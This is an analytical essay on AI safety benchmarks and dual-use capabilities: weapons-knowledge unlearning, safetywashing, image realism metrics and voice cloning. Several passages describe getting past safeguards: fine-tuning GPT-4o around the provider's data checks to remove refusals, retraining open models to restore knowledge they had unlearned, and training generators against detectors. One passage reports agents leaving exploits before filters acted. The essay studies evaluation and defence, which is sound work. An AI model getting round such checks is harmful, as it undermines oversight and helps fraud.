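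RVCBench also shows how a new metric can create a new hazard. Speakers can add faint noise to their recordings to prevent cloning, and Jin and colleagues list vulnerability to this noise among the cloning models' limitations. They also found that clones expressed emotion less reliably when reading scam scripts than ordinary sentences, and called this a "clear failure mode" in terms of robustness. A developer who fixed both problems would raise the model's benchmark score and also make it more useful for fraud.

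### Benchmarks on which lower is better

A reversed benchmark asks hazardous questions and rewards a model for not knowing the answers. The best-known example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to build (Li, Pan and colleagues, *The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget, lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cyber security and 408 on chemistry.

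Li and colleagues wanted to avoid publishing dangerous information, so they wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. They removed 122 biology questions that experts thought too sensitive and kept them as a private test. The model they checked scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before its hazardous knowledge was removed and afterward, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the more sensitive ones.

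Each question has four choices, so the target is 25%, the score from guessing. A model that scored 0% would have to know the right answers to avoid them. Researchers also report the model's score on a test of general knowledge, usually MMLU, because anyone can reach 25% by ruining a model.

They lower the score through unlearning, which is further training intended to remove particular knowledge. The method in the WMDP paper minimizes a sum of two terms:

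L = L_forget + α × L_retain

An early version of the method used the forget term to push the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards that of a novice. The retain term penalizes changes in the model's activity on ordinary text, and α sets the balance between the two terms. In 2024 this version cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cyber score from 42.9% to 24.9%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and defenders need.

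Researchers still use WMDP in this way. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports scores close to chance. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than one point. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model treated like this can run it without the redirection.

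Keeping the score low has been much harder. Li and colleagues warned in 2024 that their work did not address people retraining an open model on the removed material. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods against this attack and found that none could prevent it.

Protection against retraining has improved somewhat since. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) retrained two versions of Zephyr-7B on 60 samples of the biology they had unlearned. The version with ordinary unlearning then answered 63% of the questions correctly, while the version with added protection answered 36%. That is a large improvement, but a serious attacker would have more than 60 samples and would try many training settings, so a low WMDP score on an open-weight model is still a poor measure of what its users could restore.

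### Safetywashing

A company could adopt a new metric and then raise it simply by building a more capable model. The title of *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) refers to presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety.

They proposed a way to check for it. They collected many models' results on ability tests and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most, to give each model one capability score. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, it is:

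ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences sum to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Someone who knew only the capability ranking could predict the safety ranking quite well.

MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers have used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability, higher than the 67.5% average correlation among the capability tests themselves. Ren and colleagues regard anything under 40% as low and recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

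Among the replacements described here, CyberGym-E2E's combined score is probably the most exposed to safetywashing. A company could present a higher score as progress in defence even if most of the gain came from triggering flaws. APE is much less exposed, given that results moved in opposite directions in the 2026 rerun. WMDP has the reverse problem, because a model with more general knowledge tends to know more about weapons. Yi-34B, for example, started with higher scores than Zephyr-7B on both MMLU and the WMDP biology questions. Its developer would have to do deliberate safety work to lower the WMDP score while keeping the general knowledge.

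Reporting a benchmark's correlation with capability takes little work, and supporters of new metrics should accept the recommendation to do so. A high correlation can expose a bad benchmark, but a low one isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good, because a benchmark that scored models at random would also have a low correlation.

### The old metric remains available

Critics also point out that changing the published metric does not stop anyone from calculating the old one. The new benchmark often makes this easy. APE's code includes an option to track the persuadee's belief after every message, although Kowal and colleagues did not use it for their results. CyberGym-E2E first records whether an agent triggered a flaw, then checks the repair. RVCBench reports speaker similarity. Someone looking for a model with dangerous knowledge can sort the WMDP results from highest to lowest.

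Supporters reply that a determined attacker will measure what he likes under any of the four positions, and that they are trying to redirect researchers, most of whom work on whatever their field rewards. This reply assumes, as a scoring cap does, that people were pursuing the capability for the credit. That is plausible for a graduate student choosing a project, but less so for a company that dubs films, whose customers want the actor's own voice whatever the leaderboard measures.

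Builders can also combine the approaches, for instance by publishing a repair-only test in full while restricting access to the harness that rewards successful attacks.

### The return of Goodhart's law

Most of the replacements are only proxies for safety, so developers can exploit the gap between the metric and the goal.

A detectability score can improve without making the public any safer. For example, a developer could add a faint tone that all nine detectors recognize but a fraudster can filter out in seconds. Someone who wants undetectable clones could also use the same detectors as a training reward, as Ye and colleagues did with images. Attempt counts have a similar weakness, since a developer could train a model to refuse APE's 600 published topics without changing how it responds to similar ones.

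The usual repairs, such as fresh test items and hidden answers, are useful again here because they make a safety score harder to fake. The organizers of a speech benchmark could keep some detectors secret and replace them every few months, and APE's released code can generate new topics. This costs money and requires ongoing work, but a failure would leave the field with a misleading safety score instead of a better weapon.

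### When someone removes the safeguards

The most serious objection to scores based on refusals is that they don't show how a model would behave if an attacker removed its safeguards. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, using a method that got past the checks on training data. Its refusal rates on the five kinds of plainly harmful topic fell from between 9% and 39% to between 0% and 2%, and the fine-tuned model attempted persuasion at least 93% of the time.

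CyberDualEval has the same limitation in a different form. Of the 5,614 refusals by closed models, 5,586 came from the provider's filters or from an automatic switch to another model. These protections sit outside the model, so they would not restrain someone who stole its parameters. GPT-6 Astra completed none of the risky tasks, so its threat score is zero, yet OpenAI rates it Critical for cyber security. In 12 of the cases counted as refusals, the filters acted only after the agent had left a working demonstration or exploit in its workspace.

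Most people use a model through its provider, with the safeguards on, so a score for the whole product describes the risk they pose and is worth publishing. But the three open-weight models in CyberDualEval show why such scores are not enough. Each refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests, and they completed between 59% and 64% of the risky tasks that Saebo and colleagues could check. Whether a user can get an exploit from models like these depends mostly on the models' ability, so somebody has to measure it.

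Supporters could therefore limit their claim to public progress benchmarks. A laboratory still needs to know what its model can do without safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues argue, and would have to run the hazardous test privately. A public leaderboard can leave that test out because its purpose is to guide what researchers improve, and they can improve repairs, detectability or the handling of borderline requests without competing on the attack itself.

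### How to test a replacement

Supporters of a new metric have to show that it changes what people build. An experiment could give several teams the same voice model, rank half of them on speaker similarity and half on intelligibility and detectability, and then measure similarity for all of them. If both groups' clones matched the original speakers equally well, the new metric would have changed what the teams reported without reducing the hazard.

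Researchers and developers also have to show that a good score holds up under attack. Unlearning researchers could report how many samples and how many hours of training it takes to restore the lost knowledge, and developers could publish attempt rates before and after an outside team has tried to remove the safeguards. For closed models, developers could report separately what the model refuses and what the filters around it block.

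Finally, developers must be able to improve the useful ability without improving the harmful one. The repair-only test in CyberGym-E2E is promising because an agent can learn to fix flaws that someone else has found. Intelligibility could be a similarly separable ability for speech. Persuasion has no obvious equivalent. APE counts attempts to persuade, which leaves open whether a model could become better at informing people without becoming better at manipulating them.

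## Does a published metric speed up the capability? The evidence from photorealistic images

Scoring caps and replacement metrics work only if people try to raise the score. Those who would withhold or reframe a benchmark think many people do, and that a public metric therefore speeds up the capability. Supporters of publishing think customer demand matters far more, since film studios, advertisers and game developers would have paid for realistic images whether or not anyone ranked the generators.

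Image generation is a useful test because it has had realism metrics for years, and people wanted realistic images before those metrics existed.

### How researchers score realism

The most common automatic score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which dates from 2017. It compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A program passes every image through Inception, a network that recognizes objects, and records the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before it names what it sees. The program then finds the mean μ of those numbers for each set, and their covariance Σ, which describes how much they vary and which of them vary together:

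FID = |μᵣ − μg|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σg − 2(ΣᵣΣg)^½)

Here r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The part before the plus sign measures how far apart the two means are, and the rest measures how much the two sets differ in variety. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 means the sets have the same mean and covariance.

To simplify, suppose each image is described by one number. The real photographs average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated images average 6 with a standard deviation of 1. The FID is then (5 − 6)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. If the generator instead repeated a single picture with a value of 6, its standard deviation would be 0 and the FID would rise to 5. A generator therefore can't get a good score by repeating one excellent picture.

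*Image Realness Assessment and Localization with Multimodal Features* (Kaushik, Biswas and Paul, 2025) points out that FID cannot grade a single image because it compares sets of images. Kaushik and colleagues trained a model to predict people's realism ratings of 600 images from each image and GPT-4.1's description of anything odd in it. On 90 images held back for testing, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings. On a second collection, whose raters had followed different instructions, the correlation fell to 0.42. The paper suggests using such scores as feedback when training generators.

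Another newer score, CMMD, also compares sets of images, but uses features from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. *HyPER-GAN* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2026), a paper on making video games look more like photographs, cites user studies that found CMMD agrees well with human judgement.

The alternative is to ask people. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, define photorealism by how poorly people tell generated images from real ones. They preferred this to asking whether an image looks photorealistic, which is a matter of opinion. In some tests, people see one image at a time and judge whether it is real, while in others they see a generated image beside a photograph and must pick one.

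In a test with pairs, a generator's win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its image as the more realistic. A judge who can't see any difference has to guess and will pick the generated image half the time, so a 50% win rate against real photographs means that the judge cannot tell the two apart. Suppose the judge recognizes the photograph in a share p of the pairs and guesses in the rest. The win rate w is then:

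w = (1 − p) / 2

A win rate of 30% implies that the judge recognized the photograph in 40% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. A rate well above 50% would mean that the judge finds the generated images more convincing than photographs, which reflects the judge's idea of a photograph more than the images' realism.

An average of 50% can also be misleading. A generator that fooled judges with every landscape and no portraits would score 50% on an even mix of the two, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could tell all of its images from photographs.

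### RealGen

RealGen, released by Ye and colleagues in December 2025, is the clearest case of a measuring tool becoming a training signal. Detectors are programs that estimate how likely an image is to be synthetic, and newspapers and websites can use them to catch fakes. Ye and colleagues used two detectors to train their image generator, giving it a higher reward when the detectors rated its images as real. Ye and colleagues also trained a language model to expand short requests into fuller descriptions.

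The paper introduced RealBench, a benchmark of 1,000 photographs and captions, and tested the result on it. GPT-5 judged which image in each pair was more realistic. Every row of the table starts from the same generator, FLUX.1-dev. The last column applies the guessing formula to the paper's win rates.

| Training reward | Win rate against photographs | Pairs in which the judge recognized the photograph |
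|---|---|---|
| None | 12.61% | 75% |
| A score of human preference (HPSv2.1) | 19.12% | 62% |
| Another score of human preference (PickScore) | 22.96% | 54% |
| Detectors | 43.41% | 13% |
| Detectors, with expanded requests | 50.15% | 0% |

Of the 13 competing models, eight won less than 30% of their pairs against photographs. The other five won between 33% and 43%.

A generator can learn to fool two particular detectors without its images looking any more real, which would be an ordinary Goodhart failure. Ye and colleagues checked for this with two evaluators that weren't used in training. One, a separate detector called Effort, gave the original generator's images an average 15% chance of being real. This rose to 32% with the detector reward and to 38% with expanded requests, compared with 25% for the best competing model. The other was GPT-5, this time grading single images, and its score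 rose from 43 to 97, compared with 81 for the best competitor. Since the improvement carried over to evaluators not used in training, most of it was probably real.

Effort still rated the average RealGen image as more likely to be synthetic than real, so software could tell the difference better than the 50.15% win rate suggests. That rate comes from GPT-5's choices, and people might notice different things.

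### Who wants realistic images

Graphics researchers were trying to imitate photographs long before FID existed. *GeRM* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this one of the field's primary objectives since it began, and cites work from 1982. It also explains why studios would pay for a shortcut. Standard rendering software simulates how light travels through a scene, but artists still have to adjust textures, wrinkles and lighting by hand, which is expensive, and even then the results look slightly too clean. A film studio needs a computer-generated building to match the live footage around it.

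Games also need speed, because the computer must draw each frame as the player moves. Pasios and Nikolaidis built a filter that makes game images look more like photographs and runs at about 79 frames a second on one high-end graphics card. An earlier method ran at about 13.

Other users want realism only because it helps with something else. Developers of vision systems, such as those in driverless cars, train them partly on game images, because a game engine can label every pixel automatically. A filter that makes the street look real but paints leaves across the sky would make some of those labels wrong. When Pasios and Nikolaidis converted images from Grand Theft Auto V to look like German streets, the earlier method got a better realism score than theirs (a CMMD of 2.87 against 3.08, where lower is better). But a standard vision system matched the labels less well on the earlier method's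 images, scoring 46.1% against 48.1% on theirs. Pasios and Nikolaidis consider preserving the original content more important than realism for this purpose.

Radoynova, Pantze and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI*, measured how much realism in synthetic training images helps. They made synthetic pictures of a virus test that uses a plate with six large wells. The virus leaves small spots, called plaques, in the cells growing in the wells. They trained a vision system on these pictures and tested it on real photographs. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the system finds more of the right objects with fewer false alarms.

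| Training images | FID | Score on wells | Score on plaques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic, low realism | 191.64 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 synthetic, medium realism | 145.50 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 synthetic, high realism | 103.27 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| 90 synthetic, high realism, and 10 real | 94.01 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 100 real | 0 | 0.98 | 0.37 |

High realism clearly helped the system find wells, but medium realism did worse than low. For plaques, medium realism did slightly better than high. FID was a useful guide for Radoynova and colleagues, but they needed accuracy on real photographs, which they could measure directly. People who use synthetic images in this way would lose little if the public rankings of realism disappeared. They also seldom need the kind of realism that worries people, since fraudsters have little use for a convincing picture of a laboratory plate.

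Film and games can't switch targets so easily, because they sell the look of the image. Ye and colleagues go further than Lu and colleagues. They describe images indistinguishable from reality as the original goal of image generation, and they think recent work has strayed from it. Researchers who study deception tend to ask for safeguards around the technology instead of a different goal. For example, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) calls for watermarks, digital signatures and better detectors.

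### How well people can tell

The best evidence of a trend comes from the research group Epoch AI. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults recognized images from early Midjourney models as AI-generated about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other large studies report different levels of accuracy, mostly because they used different images. Roca and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 answers that 12,500 people gave in an online quiz in August 2024. The team deliberately mixed easy and hard images, and the players were right 62% of the time. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 difficult images, and its 165 participants were right only 54% of the time.

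Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found that people did much better. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 participants judged portraits from a pool of real photographs and images made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and were right 85.2% of the time. A single face against a plain background may be easier to judge, since Roca and colleagues found that their players did best on pictures of people and worst on landscapes. Among participants using phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each year of age, or about 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65.

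AI-generated portraits are not always easy to detect, however. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* bases that conclusion on ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities.

The choice of images matters for judging the hazard as well as for comparing studies. Kamali and colleagues made more than 3,000 images, kept 450 that did not look synthetic at first glance, and collected 749,828 answers from 50,444 people. They found that this kind of selection significantly affected how accurately people answered. A fraudster with one victim in mind can make 100 pictures and send the best, so results on hand-picked images are a better guide to that danger, while results on average images are more relevant when someone floods a website with unchecked ones.

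Video studies show a similar spread. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people labelled a mix of real, partly generated and wholly generated clips, and were right 75.3% of the time. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 people were shown 36 clips and were right 60% of the time. They identified 79% of the clips animated from a still image as generated, but only 43% of those generated from a written description. They took the other 57% of the text-to-video clips for real, not far below the 64% of real clips that they correctly called real.

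The largest video study, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), had three reviewers judge each of 16,038 generated and 1,812 real videos. Their judgements were right 60.3% of the time for generated videos and 71.9% for real ones. Reviewers could also answer "uncertain", which counted as a failure, so their scores are lower than they would be with a two-way choice. The three studies used such different clips that the drop from 75% to about 60% is not good evidence of a trend.

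Accuracy also depends on the viewer. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that 283 people with exceptional face recognition did better than 381 ordinary participants. Macdonald (2026), in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, reports that training people to look for the right cues nearly doubled their accuracy. A falling human score could therefore understate how much generators have improved if the public is also learning to spot their images.

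Suspicion also leads people to mistake real photographs for fakes. In the Microsoft quiz, the three images that players misjudged most often were all real. Only 12.6% of answers correctly identified an official photograph of American troops in Afghanistan as real, probably because its light and colours looked artificial.

### Metric or demand

RealGen comes closest to testing experimentally whether a metric speeds up the capability. Ye and colleagues trained the same generator with different rewards, and the detector reward produced about twice the win rate of either preference score. Some of the gain over the original generator may have come from an initial round of training on real photographs, but the gap between the rewards is large. Training on a score that tracks realism can evidently speed up gains in realism, and researchers have found the same with scores for persuasion.

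Other statements by graphics researchers support this. Ye and colleagues thought the main obstacle to training for photorealism was the lack of an objective measure that needed no human raters. Lu and colleagues likewise complained that they had no explicit realism signal to optimize.

But neither team needed a published benchmark to get past the obstacle. Lu and colleagues used vision-language models, which can interpret pictures as well as text, to help build pairs of images in which one looked slightly more like a photograph than the other. They then trained their system to move from the less realistic image to the more realistic one. Ye and colleagues introduced RealBench together with RealGen, so the benchmark cannot have drawn them to the problem. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator, have used a private critic since 2014. One network makes images,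 another is trained to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that, by 2021, people often did no better than chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones.

Anyone who wants a realism score can also ask a general-purpose model for one, as Ye and colleagues did with GPT-5. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) suggests that such models are already good judges. Withholding a realism benchmark would therefore do little to stop people from measuring realism. Withholding detectors might do more, but newspapers and websites need them. A detector's owner could instead limit how many images each outsider submits, as a third party might with a private test harness. The proposal to report detectability beside quality needs the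 same limit.

A public ranking might still speed up progress by attracting people and money, even if it supplies no training signal. Some evidence suggests that the field's choice of metric has shaped its pictures. Roca and colleagues suggest that developers tuned their generators for attractive images, which gave the pictures a polished studio look that the public learned to recognize. In the Microsoft quiz, people did worse than chance on faces from GANs, an older technology, because those faces resembled amateur snapshots. If that explanation is right, years of rewarding attractive images delayed realism, though only partly, since even the preference scores raised the win rate somewhat in Ye and colleagues' comparison.

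The case for demand is just as incomplete. Google's Nano-Banana won 42.17% of its pairs against photographs, about one point less than RealGen did without expanded requests. Google, a commercial developer, almost matched RealGen with its own methods, but those may have included a private realism score. Das's trend from 71% to 54% doesn't favor either explanation, because we would expect it under both. Every generator in these studies comes from a field that has realism metrics, so there is no comparison group to show how fast generators would have improved without them.

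On this evidence, demand probably drives most of the investment, while metrics influence which qualities improve first. If a team stopped publishing realism scores, it would slow the field a little at best. Releasing a strong detector in full could speed up progress considerably, even though the detector was meant for protection.

### Separating the two causes

Researchers could look for a kind of image that gained a popular realism benchmark while a similar kind did not. They would have the same sort of people judge both kinds before and after, and compare the changes:

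effect = (fall in accuracy with the benchmark) − (fall in accuracy without it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's accuracy on generated portraits falls from 80% to 65% in the year after a portrait benchmark appears, while their accuracy on generated interiors falls from 75% to 70%. Accuracy fell by 15 points on portraits and 5 on interiors, so the benchmark might account for the 10-point difference. The comparison works only if both had been falling at the same rate beforehand. Comparing accuracy levels instead of declines would mislead, because people seem to be better at spotting flaws in generated faces than in generated landscapes.

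Developers' own records would be more direct evidence. A company knows which scores it used to choose between versions of its generator, whether it began using them after publication, and how much it spent on realism at customers' request. Auditors could collect this information without revealing any training method.

A generator that wins half its pairs against photographs has little more to gain on RealBench, so what developers do next is another test of whether the score motivated them. If they now lose interest in the realism of still images, it did, and a scoring cap might work in other fields. If they keep spending on realism, demand was enough to drive the work without the score.

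## Does withholding buy time? The evidence from voice cloning

Voice cloning is a good test case for withholding, because Microsoft and OpenAI each built a strong voice cloner and did not release it widely. Supporters and critics disagree about whether withholding delays misuse long enough for banks, telephone companies and the public to improve their defences.

### How researchers score a cloned voice

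The user gives a voice cloner a short recording, called the prompt, and a text to read aloud. Researchers usually report four scores for the resulting speech.

Word error rate (WER) measures whether the speech is intelligible. A speech-recognition program transcribes the clip, and the researchers compare the transcript with the original text:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate (WER) is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words in the text. One wrong word and one missing word in a 20-word sentence give a WER of 10%.

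Listeners give two more scores. For naturalness, they compare the clone with a real recording and rate it from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better), so an average above zero means they preferred the clone. For similarity, they rate how much a clip sounds like the person in the prompt, from 1 to 5.

The fourth score is automatic. A network converts each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that comes out much the same for any two recordings of one person. The similarity of two recordings is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings a and b:

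similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its numbers' squares. The highest possible score is 1.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The embedding of a bank customer's stored recording is (3, 4), that of an early clone of her voice is (5, 0), and that of a later clone is (4, 3). All three have a length of 5. The early clone scores 15/25, or 0.6, and the later one scores 24/25, or 0.96. If the bank accepts any caller who scores above 0.8, only the later clone would be accepted.

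The standard similarity score comes from this kind of check. *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026), a paper on open speech models, follows the official procedure for Seed-TTS-Eval, a widely used test of voice cloners. The procedure takes its embeddings from a network fine-tuned for speaker verification, the task of confirming that a speaker is who they claim to be. A team that raises its similarity score therefore also brings its clones closer to passing a voice check like those used by banks, even if it doesn't intend to.

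A bank may use a different verification network, which gives some protection. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) scored cloners with two such networks and found that they often ranked the systems differently. But scores have risen so far that, in the same report, clones from a system called Seed-TTS score higher than real recordings on both parts of Seed-TTS-Eval, with 0.762 against 0.734 in English and 0.796 against 0.755 in Chinese.

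A clone can score higher than the real person because the test compares every clip with the prompt recording. A second recording of the same person may differ from the prompt in mood or background noise, whereas a cloner tends to reproduce everything in the prompt. OpenAI warns customers that its model "copies exactly what you give it", including pauses and habits.

Some researchers work directly on raising the similarity score. *Time-Layer Adaptive Alignment for Speaker Similarity in Flow-Matching Based Zero-Shot TTS* (2025) describes a training method that raised the score by 2.2% and reached a given level 2.9 times as fast.

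### VALL-E 2 and the claim of human parity

In June 2024, Microsoft announced that VALL-E 2 had reached human parity, which Chen and colleagues defined as beating real recordings on word error rate, naturalness and listeners' ratings of speaker similarity. They also reported an automatic similarity score but left it out of the definition.

Twenty native speakers of American English rated the clips. The tests covered 40 speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and 60 from VCTK, whose speakers have a wide range of accents. The prompts for LibriSpeech were whole utterances of four to ten seconds. For VCTK, the table gives results for two versions of the model, both with three-second prompts. The paired version is faster because it processes the codes that represent sound in pairs. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the real recordings.

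| Test | Word error rate | Naturalness of clone | Similarity, listeners | Similarity, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 1.6% / 1.5% | +0.033 | 4.13 / 4.61 | 0.779 / 0.643 |
| VCTK, standard version | 0.3% / 0.9% | +0.207 | 4.47 / 4.42 | 0.623 / 0.447 |
| VCTK, paired version | 0.3% / 1.5% | +0.163 | 4.47 / 4.47 | 0.623 / 0.426 |

On LibriSpeech, VALL-E 2 beat the real recordings on all three of Microsoft's criteria, although its small lead in naturalness could be chance. On VCTK, neither version beat the real recordings on listeners' ratings of similarity, so neither met Microsoft's definition. Longer prompts widened the gap. With ten seconds of speech to copy, the two versions scored 3.95 and 4.26, against 4.74 for real recordings.

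On LibriSpeech, listeners thought the clones sounded more like the speaker than the speaker's own recordings did, but the verification network scored the clones clearly lower than the recordings. Almost half of that gap came from the audio compression that VALL-E 2 uses, since compressing and rebuilding the real recordings lowered their score from 0.779 to 0.715. A bank's software might therefore have caught some clones in 2024 that would have fooled a relative.

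The automatic scores are useful even to someone who never trains a model. Chen and colleagues generated five attempts at each LibriSpeech clip with VALL-E 2 and used the similarity and error scores to choose the best. Average similarity rose from 0.643 to 0.687, and the word error rate fell from 1.5% to 0.7%. They used a verification network that anyone can download, so a fraudster could sort his own attempts the same way.

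Microsoft withheld the model itself. Chen and colleagues called it purely a research project and wrote that any wider use should include a detector for synthetic speech and a way for speakers to approve the use of their voices. In July 2026, Microsoft still stated on its *VALL-E Family* page that it had no plans to expand public access. It gave the same notice for VALL-E R, a related system.

The paper did explain how to build VALL-E 2. This type of voice cloner produces speech one sound code at a time, and the original VALL-E could get stuck in an endless loop. VALL-E 2 first picks from the most likely codes. If the chosen code already makes up more than a tenth of the last ten codes, it draws again from all possible codes. Chen and colleagues called this repetition aware sampling and published the algorithm with its settings.

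They also named their training data, 50,000 hours of openly available audiobooks, and found that 10,000 hours worked nearly as well on LibriSpeech. They trained the model on 16 graphics processors and used open-source programs to turn sound into codes and back. Even without the finished model, outsiders had most of what they needed to make one.

### How soon open systems caught up

The method spread within about two months. *Fun-CosyVoice3-0.5B-2512* (2025) includes the development history of CosyVoice, an open voice cloner, which shows that "Repetition Aware Sampling" was added in August 2024. The developers very probably took the idea from Microsoft's paper, since they used the paper's name for it.

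A system of similar quality followed soon afterwards. *F5-TTS* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes a voice cloner trained on public recordings in just over a week, using eight graphics processors. In English, listeners preferred its clones to real recordings by 0.31 points and rated them almost as similar to the speaker (3.89 against 3.91), and the clones had fewer word errors. In Mandarin, the clones scored higher than real recordings on naturalness and similarity but had more word errors. F5-TTS fell short of Microsoft's definition of parity on one measure in each language. Different people rated different recordings in the two projects, so the comparison is rough, but F5-TTS seems to have come about as close to parity as VALL-E 2 did on VCTK.

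The F5-TTS paper first appeared in October 2024, four months after Microsoft's announcement, and according to its May 2025 version, all the code and trained models are public. An open model of roughly this quality therefore arrived between four and eleven months after VALL-E 2. The F5-TTS developers named voice spoofing as a risk and called watermarks and a detector "imperative".

Microsoft's published method probably did little to help F5-TTS, which generates a whole clip at once instead of choosing one code after another, so it has no use for repetition aware sampling. The F5-TTS paper compares its results with VALL-E 2's, but it also cites three other systems whose speech is almost indistinguishable from a person's. If Microsoft had also kept its score and method secret, CosyVoice might have improved a little more slowly, but F5-TTS would probably have arrived at about the same time.

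Outsiders also rebuilt closed systems from their published descriptions. Chen, Niu and colleagues rebuilt E2 TTS, another 2024 system. Their version scored 0.71 for automatic similarity on the English test, higher than their own F5-TTS. *DiFlow-TTS* (2025) lists the first VALL-E among the systems with publicly available code and trained models.

By 2026, building a voice cloner depended even less on private resources. For *PilotTTS*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a cloner on 200,000 hours of speech from public sources, cleaned the recordings with publicly available tools, and released the result with its code. One of those tools was a synthetic speech detector, which helped improve the cloner by removing machine-made clips from the training data. The cloner's English similarity score was 0.815, higher than Seed-TTS's, but the paper does not name the network that produced the score,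 so the two figures may not be comparable.

Hobbyists can now clone voices. In *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*, Ronacher (2026) describes looking for a distinctive narrator for a computer game he was building with his children. He took 28 seconds of his own voice from a recorded conference talk, and nothing would have stopped him from using another speaker's talk instead. Qwen3-TTS can work from a few seconds of audio, and its clones were the hardest to detect of those Jin and colleagues tested.

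### Voice Engine

OpenAI built its voice cloner, Voice Engine, well before Microsoft announced VALL-E 2. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company first developed it in late 2022 and began showing it to policymakers in the summer of 2023. Voice Engine needs 15 seconds of speech to clone a voice. OpenAI used it in its own products, including ChatGPT's voice mode, but only with the voices of professional actors.

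In March 2024, OpenAI let a small group of partners use its voice-cloning tool if they got each speaker's permission and told listeners that the speech was synthetic. OpenAI also added a watermark and monitored use. It said it also wanted to persuade banks and others to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. OpenAI thus told defenders what to fix while it held back the tool from the public, as supporters of withholding recommend.

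Fortune (2024) reported in the same month that several start-ups already offered voice cloning, some of it to the general public. By then, New Hampshire authorities were investigating automated calls, made to thousands of voters, that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. OpenAI's caution could not protect people from anyone willing to use another supplier.

Withholding Voice Engine may still have prevented some casual abuse. More than a year after the announcement, the technology news site BGR noted that the tool was still available only to a short list of partners. Its writer worried about ordinary people cloning a friend's voice for fun, as well as about professional criminals. Many pranksters would use a voice cloner only if it were built into ChatGPT, whereas a criminal will look for another tool.

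OpenAI has since loosened its restrictions. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices, though still only for eligible customers. As of October 2026, a customer who wants to clone a voice must supply a sample and a second recording of the same person reading a set sentence of consent. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's new models also require a consent check before cloning a voice from 30 seconds of audio.

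A consent recording is a voice check, so open voice cloners may weaken it. Someone could use an open cloner to fake the victim reading the required sentence, then submit that recording to a better commercial service. OpenAI would then have to stop the impersonator through customer screening or use a detector that flags the recording as synthetic.

### Eleven days of VibeVoice

Microsoft instead released its next major speech generator openly. VibeVoice-TTS came out on August 25, 2025, according to the *VibeVoice* project page (2025), and could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers. Microsoft removed the code on September 5 because it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent".

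The removal had limited effect because the page still links to a trained version of the model, and anyone who downloaded the code in the first 11 days could keep it. Li, Guo and colleagues included VibeVoice in their comparison of cloners the following May. Its English similarity score was 0.689, below the 0.734 for real recordings. People had therefore misused Microsoft's cloner even though it was far from the best by that measure.

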